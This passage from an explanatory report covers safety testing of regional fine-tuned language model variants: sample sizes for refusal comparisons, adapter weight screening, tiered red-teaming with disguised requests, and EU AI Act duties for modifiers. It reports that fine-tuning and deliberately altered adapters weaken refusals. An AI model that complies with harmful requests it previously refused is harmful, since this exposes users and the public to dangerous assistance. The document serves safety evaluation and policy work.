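They also advise having a native speaker read a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. One reader may not be enough. On 150 Korean prompts for IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, one reader marked 83 of the parent's answers and 84 of the variant's as unsafe. On a third of those prompts, two later readers each marked about twice as many answers unsafe for the variant as for the parent. The readers apparently had different ideas of what counts as unsafe, so the developer should agree on examples with them before they start.

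### What must match and what may differ

Before testing, the developer should decide which behaviour must be the same throughout the family and how large a difference is acceptable. These are possible criteria:

| Behaviour | May it vary by country? | Possible criterion for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing serious harm | No | The test rules out a compliance rate 2 points or more above the parent's in each language |
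| Answering harmless requests | No | The test rules out a refusal rate 3 points or more above the parent's |
| Facts and confidence | No | Changing only the user's country leaves the substance the same, and calibration is no worse |
| Local law | Yes | The variant applies the rule where it holds, ignores it elsewhere and discloses omissions |
| Customs and tone | Yes | Local reviewers find the answers appropriate |
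| Ability in the local language | Only for the better | Scores are no lower than the parent's |

Comparing a variant with its parent is not enough if the parent already complies with many harmful requests. In the study of low-resource languages, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, so a variant at 93% would be within a limit of 2 points above the parent. The developer therefore also needs a maximum compliance rate that applies to every variant and language. Small losses can also accumulate across releases. If each new version is 1.5 points worse than the last, six updates add 9 points without any single update exceeding the limit. Comparing every version with the original parent prevents this.

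An average can also hide failures on the most dangerous requests, such as help with a nerve agent, so a person should review every such request that the parent refused and the variant fulfilled. The test also needs enough prompts, because a model that fulfils none of n requests could still have a true fulfilment rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 requests and 1% after 300.

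Tests of local law need both prompts that the law restricts and prompts that it allows. In the opinion-poll example, the developer would ask country A's variant for current national polls, past results and polls abroad, then ask country B's variant the same questions. A model that withholds every poll would pass the question about current national polls in country A but fail the others.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

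Suppose the parent and the variant each comply with about 10% of harmful requests, and the developer gives each model 440 prompts, the size of SORRY-Bench. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% margin on the difference would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 440) ≈ 0.040.

Even if the two models got exactly the same score, the variant could really be up to 4 points worse. A finding of "no significant difference" from a test this small is therefore weak evidence of safety.

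To rule out a worsening of 2 points, each model needs about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 2,800 prompts.

The value 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a variant that is really 2 points worse than its parent, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as safe. Lowering the 5% limit to 2.5% raises the number of prompts needed to about 3,500. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can calculate such sample sizes.

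Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because a request that one model refuses is usually one that the other refuses too. Let b be the share of prompts that only the variant fulfils and c the share that only the parent fulfils. The margin is then

1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

If b and c are both 3%, the margin with 440 prompts falls from 4.0 to 2.3 points, and about 930 prompts are enough to rule out a 2-point worsening. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question and reporting their standard errors with the scores.

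Pairing helps less when training changes many answers. In one of Nikkumbh and colleagues' runs, the guard's verdict changed on 53 of 291 Korean prompts. The overall rates imply that 47 answers went from unflagged to flagged and 6 went the other way. The margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points with pairing and 5.2 without it. The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the verdict changed. If training had made no difference, those 53 would have split roughly evenly, so a split of 47 to 6 is strong evidence of a change.

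Several versions of one request don't count as separate requests. XL-SafetyBench has 450 attack prompts per country but only 150 underlying requests. If the results for three versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the 450 prompts carry as much information as

450 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 225

independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

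Random seeds add variation that no number of prompts can remove. In the three runs of Nikkumbh and colleagues' main experiment, the guard flagged 19.2%, 15.5% and 18.9% of Korean answers, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. For s training runs and n prompts, the uncertainty is roughly

standard error² = σ_seed²/s + σ_prompt²/n.

With one run, the margin stays at about 4 points or more however large n is. This limit applies to claims about a training recipe, such as whether a set of Ukrainian text weakens refusals. A developer who only wants to release one finished model can test that model and ignore the seed term, but has to test again after retraining, even on the same data.

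### False alarms across 480 combinations

If no combination is worse than the parent and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 24 of the 480 will still appear worse. If the test instead requires evidence that each combination is less than 2 points worse, and each has an 80% chance of passing, about 96 will fail even though none is worse than the parent.

*evalci* offers two standard corrections. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm across all comparisons at or below 5%, but its strictest step uses a threshold of 0.05/480, or about 0.0001, which makes real problems much easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the combinations it flags, so it suits a first screening better.

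The developer can also retest flagged combinations with new prompts, since reusing the old ones would mostly repeat the same chance result. At a 5% error rate, only about one of the 24 false alarms should be flagged again.

The developer can further reduce the number of answers needed by pooling results from the 40 combinations that share each language adapter. If each combination gets 70 different prompts, the developer has 2,800 comparisons per adapter and needs 33,600 answers from the whole family. Giving every combination 2,800 prompts would require 1.3 million answers. But an average over 40 combinations can hide one bad one. If one combination's compliance rises from 10% to 40%, the average rises by only 0.75 points. Seventy prompts are enough to reveal a jump that large in a single combination, so the developer should check each combination's rate as well as the average.

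Computing time is unlikely to be the main expense for small models. Nikkumbh and colleagues ran 43 cloud jobs for a total of $39.60, though they ran the main experiment on a laptop. Finding native speakers to write prompts and read answers is harder than getting computing time.

### Screening adapters by their weights

A developer could examine the adapter files first and test only the suspicious ones. Paul (2026) tried this with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Ten of the adapters were healthy, trained on good example answers. Most of the others were made either by DPO with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers, or by activation steering, which writes a chosen change directly into the adapter without training.

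For each layer, Paul measured the size of the weight change, how evenly it was spread over its main directions, and how closely those directions matched the average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on these measurements perfectly separated healthy from altered adapters in a test of 11. It also distinguished the two kinds of reversed preference. Adapters that had learned to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones.

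The perfect score is limited evidence that the classifier can detect harm. All the healthy adapters came from ordinary training on examples and none from DPO, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. Adapters within each DPO group also shared their training data and differed mainly in how long they had trained, so the classifier had trained on adapters similar to those in its test.

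When Paul trained the classifier only on healthy and DPO adapters, it gave every steering adapter a lower risk score than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters produced only incoherent text, so it is unclear how the classifier would score working adapters from a method it wasn't trained on. The classifier also gave high risk scores to adapters that had learned to prefer unhelpful answers, although their compliance rate was only 15.3%.

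The size of a change isn't a reliable guide either. When Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes to Tiny Aya Global as large as those from harmless fine-tuning, the flagged share of Korean answers moved by only 0.3 points, compared with 14.1 points for the real adapter. In Ma and colleagues' study, some uncensored models had barely more overlap with the refusal direction than a mathematics adapter did.

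Paul made all the altered adapters deliberately, and none was for a region or language. A developer with many adapters from one training method could use weight measurements to choose unusual ones for earlier or deeper testing. An ordinary-looking adapter should still get the same behavioural tests as the rest.

### Three levels of testing

The developer can run cheap checks on the whole family and save the expensive ones for the systems where they are most useful.

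| Level | Systems | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | All 480 combinations | About 70 harmful prompts, some harmless ones, the local rules, and checks for broken text and unusual weights |
| Full | At least one combination for each language, plus any that the basic tests flag | About 1,000 paired harmful prompts in each relevant language, local harms, over-refusal, honesty, ability and human readers |
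| Adaptive | The parent and the riskiest variants | Automated searches, disguised requests and skilled people trying to defeat the refusals |

The riskiest variants include those in languages where the parent refuses poorly, those merged with another developer's model, and those trained on unchecked text. A variant that gives medical advice or serves millions of people also deserves more testing because a failure would do more harm. The adaptive level is necessary because Gemma-2-9B complied with 2% of plain harmful requests but 64% of disguised ones.

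An adaptive comparison needs a separate search against each model, with the same number of attempts. If the developer searches only against the parent and reuses the successful prompts on the variant, the parent will have failed every prompt, and the variant will look safer than it is. XL-SafetyBench has a similar limitation because it includes only attacks that had worked on one of three other models. Successful attacks are still useful as a quick extra test for the rest of the family, as long as the developer doesn't treat the results as a fair comparison with the parent.

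After an update, the developer should rerun the basic tests on every combination that contains the changed part.

| Change | Combinations to retest |
|---|---|
| One language adapter | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Rules for one legal setting | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| One domain adapter | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| The parent, a shared filter or the compression method | 480 |

When a developer moves to a new parent model, they should compare each new variant with both its new parent and the version that people already use. For example, adapters built for Gemma 3 won't fit Gemma 4, so a developer who switches needs new variants. These could refuse harmful requests as reliably as Gemma 4 does, but less reliably than the variants they replace.

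## Who must test a variant under EU rules

Among model developers, the European Union's AI Act requires only those behind the most advanced models to carry out adversarial testing. A small team that adapts an open-weight model for one country normally has no such duty, even if its adapter weakens the parent model's refusals.

### Models, systems and modifications

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. Gemma is a model, while an assistant that a ministry builds on it, with its own instructions, filters and website, is a system. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Providers can be based outside the EU, so the Act could apply to Siaivo if its developers offered it in the EU. INSAIT, which developed MamayLM, is based in the EU.

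According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

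The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects a change to have this effect when it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

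| Who | Main duties as a model provider | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content | Not required |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Required |
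| Modifier above the one-third threshold | Documentation of the change and the new training data, plus all the systemic-risk duties if the parent has systemic risk | Required only if the parent has systemic risk |
| Modifier below the threshold | Usually none | Not required |

Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk can skip most of the documentation. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their duties.

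The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the compute figure is only an indicative criterion, so a smaller change could in principle make someone a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, any later fine-tuning by that provider or on its behalf remains part of the same model. Google's duties would therefore cover a version of Gemma that Google trained on Ukrainian text, but it would be much less clear who was responsible if another organisation did the same training.

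The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists 11 changes. None of them alters the one-third rule, and model providers' duties still apply.

### The arithmetic for an adapter

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token:

C ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore used about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Training an adapter for this model on 100 million tokens takes at most 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. The true figure is lower because the computer doesn't have to calculate updates for the fixed weights.

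A modifier who can't be expected to know or estimate the parent model's training compute uses a fallback threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the parent has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it doesn't. The table compares four ways of modifying the 70-billion-weight model against both thresholds.

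| Modification | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold | Share of the lower fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% | 0.13% |
| Continued pretraining, 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.2% | 13% |
| Continued pretraining, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 2% | 126% |
| Continued pretraining, 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 6,300% |

A national project that continues pretraining on 100 billion tokens is far below the threshold if the parent's developer has published the model's size and number of training tokens. If the developer has kept them secret and the project can't estimate the compute, the fallback threshold applies, and the same training makes the project a provider. Training an ordinary adapter takes far less compute than either threshold.

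Merging is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists weight merging among the uses of compute that count. Adding two sets of weights takes almost no compute, so the classification depends on how much of each ingredient model's earlier training the developer has to include. The guidelines also don't specify whether small modifications add up over time, and Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total.

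### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that those making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". Slaughter and May report that the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold now, but more in future.

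Compute is a reasonable, if imperfect, guide to how much a model could have learned, but a poor guide to whether it still refuses dangerous requests, since adapters trained on 1,000 harmless examples can change refusals substantially. A threshold based on behaviour would identify risky variants better, but modifiers would have to test their models to find out whether they had crossed it, which is part of the burden the Commission wants to spare them.

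Lowering the compute threshold for modifiers would not by itself lead to much more safety testing. If the parent model is not classed as a systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the change and the data. Even the original developer of the 70-billion-weight model has no automatic duty to do adversarial testing, because its training compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 14 billion weights trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁴, an eighth of that threshold. Most of the models in the research on adapters and refusals have 14 billion weights or fewer.

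### Who is responsible for a small modification

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep a model's documentation accurate after someone else makes a modification below the threshold. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible. There may be an exception when the modifier releases the model under its own name or trademark, as INSAIT did with MamayLM and AI Sweden did with its Nordic model. The exception comes from the EU's general guide to product rules, which the guidelines cite, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI models.

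The original provider may not know that a variant exists, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider about their changes. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require such reports, secure audit rights and restrict certain kinds of fine-tuning. This is difficult for open-weight models. A provider that restricts modification too much loses the exemptions for open-source models, although the guidelines allow reasonable limits on dangerous uses.

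### Lighter testing for a "similarly safe" model

Companies can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter covers only the duties for models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter therefore doesn't cover most regional variants, but it shows how regulators might treat a model that closely resembles one already tested.

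The comparison starts with a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The company must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A second model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions.

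| Condition | Would a regional adapter meet it? |
|---|---|
| The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | Probably for weapons, but less clearly for manipulation, since a model that writes better Ukrainian can also persuade Ukrainians better |
| The model scores no higher than the reference model on short tests of general and risk-related abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk | Probably in English, but its scores in the local language should rise |
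| No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think the risk has risen | Only if the refusals have held up |

The company has to judge these conditions separately for each systemic risk. The chapter names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A variant could meet the conditions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm but not for harmful manipulation. Many of the refusals that researchers test, such as refusals to help with ordinary fraud, don't concern any of the four risks.

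An adapter that removed every refusal could still meet the second condition, which covers only abilities. The third condition should rule it out, since the chapter lists training a model to refuse as an example of a safeguard. But that condition covers "known" differences, and a company that hasn't compared refusals might not know of any. It would still have to consider what it could reasonably foresee and leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty. Given the published evidence on benign fine-tuning, a company could hardly justify the claim without comparing the variant's refusals with the parent's in the local language.

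If a variant qualifies for a particular risk, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study the model after release. If the variant qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report. It must still do its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office how the variant meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

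A ministry that downloads a model could rarely use this route, even if it signed the Code. It would need all the information required for a full risk assessment of the parent, and the weights alone don't provide that.

The route suits the original provider better. The chapter's glossary treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as one model, but allows the provider to compare individual versions. If further training materially changes a model's abilities or tendencies, the provider must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. To the extent that its risk decision depends on safeguards, it must also check that they withstand deliberate attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Such a test could reveal fragile refusals, but it wouldn't show how ordinary training on Ukrainian text affects them.

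### What remains for a small modifier

A modifier who turns the variant into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, which brings separate duties. The provider must ensure that a chatbot tells users they are talking to an AI and that generated content carries a machine-readable mark. Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, but a government assistant that only answers general questions might not count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed the stricter rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stricter rules cover risks such as unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy, so they could require some of the tests that the model rules don't.

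From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards, even if their makers didn't intend it. The amendment lists refusal training as a possible safeguard, so a regional developer whose product can generate images would have a legal reason to check that the product still refuses such requests. The ban matters much less for a text-only assistant.

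The AI Office supervises a system if the same company, or companies in one group, made both the system and its model. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including most assistants built on another company's model. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point.

Enforcement against model providers is further along. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic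 risk received extra questions about their additional duties. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

If the parent model has systemic risk, its provider's monitoring could also reveal a problem in a variant. Companies that sign the Code agree to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, supporting outside research and watching public forums. They also agree to make it easier for modifiers to report serious incidents. But a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't automatically share its users' conversations with the original provider. The provider might not learn that the variant had stopped refusing dangerous requests unless the ministry, a researcher or a user reported it.
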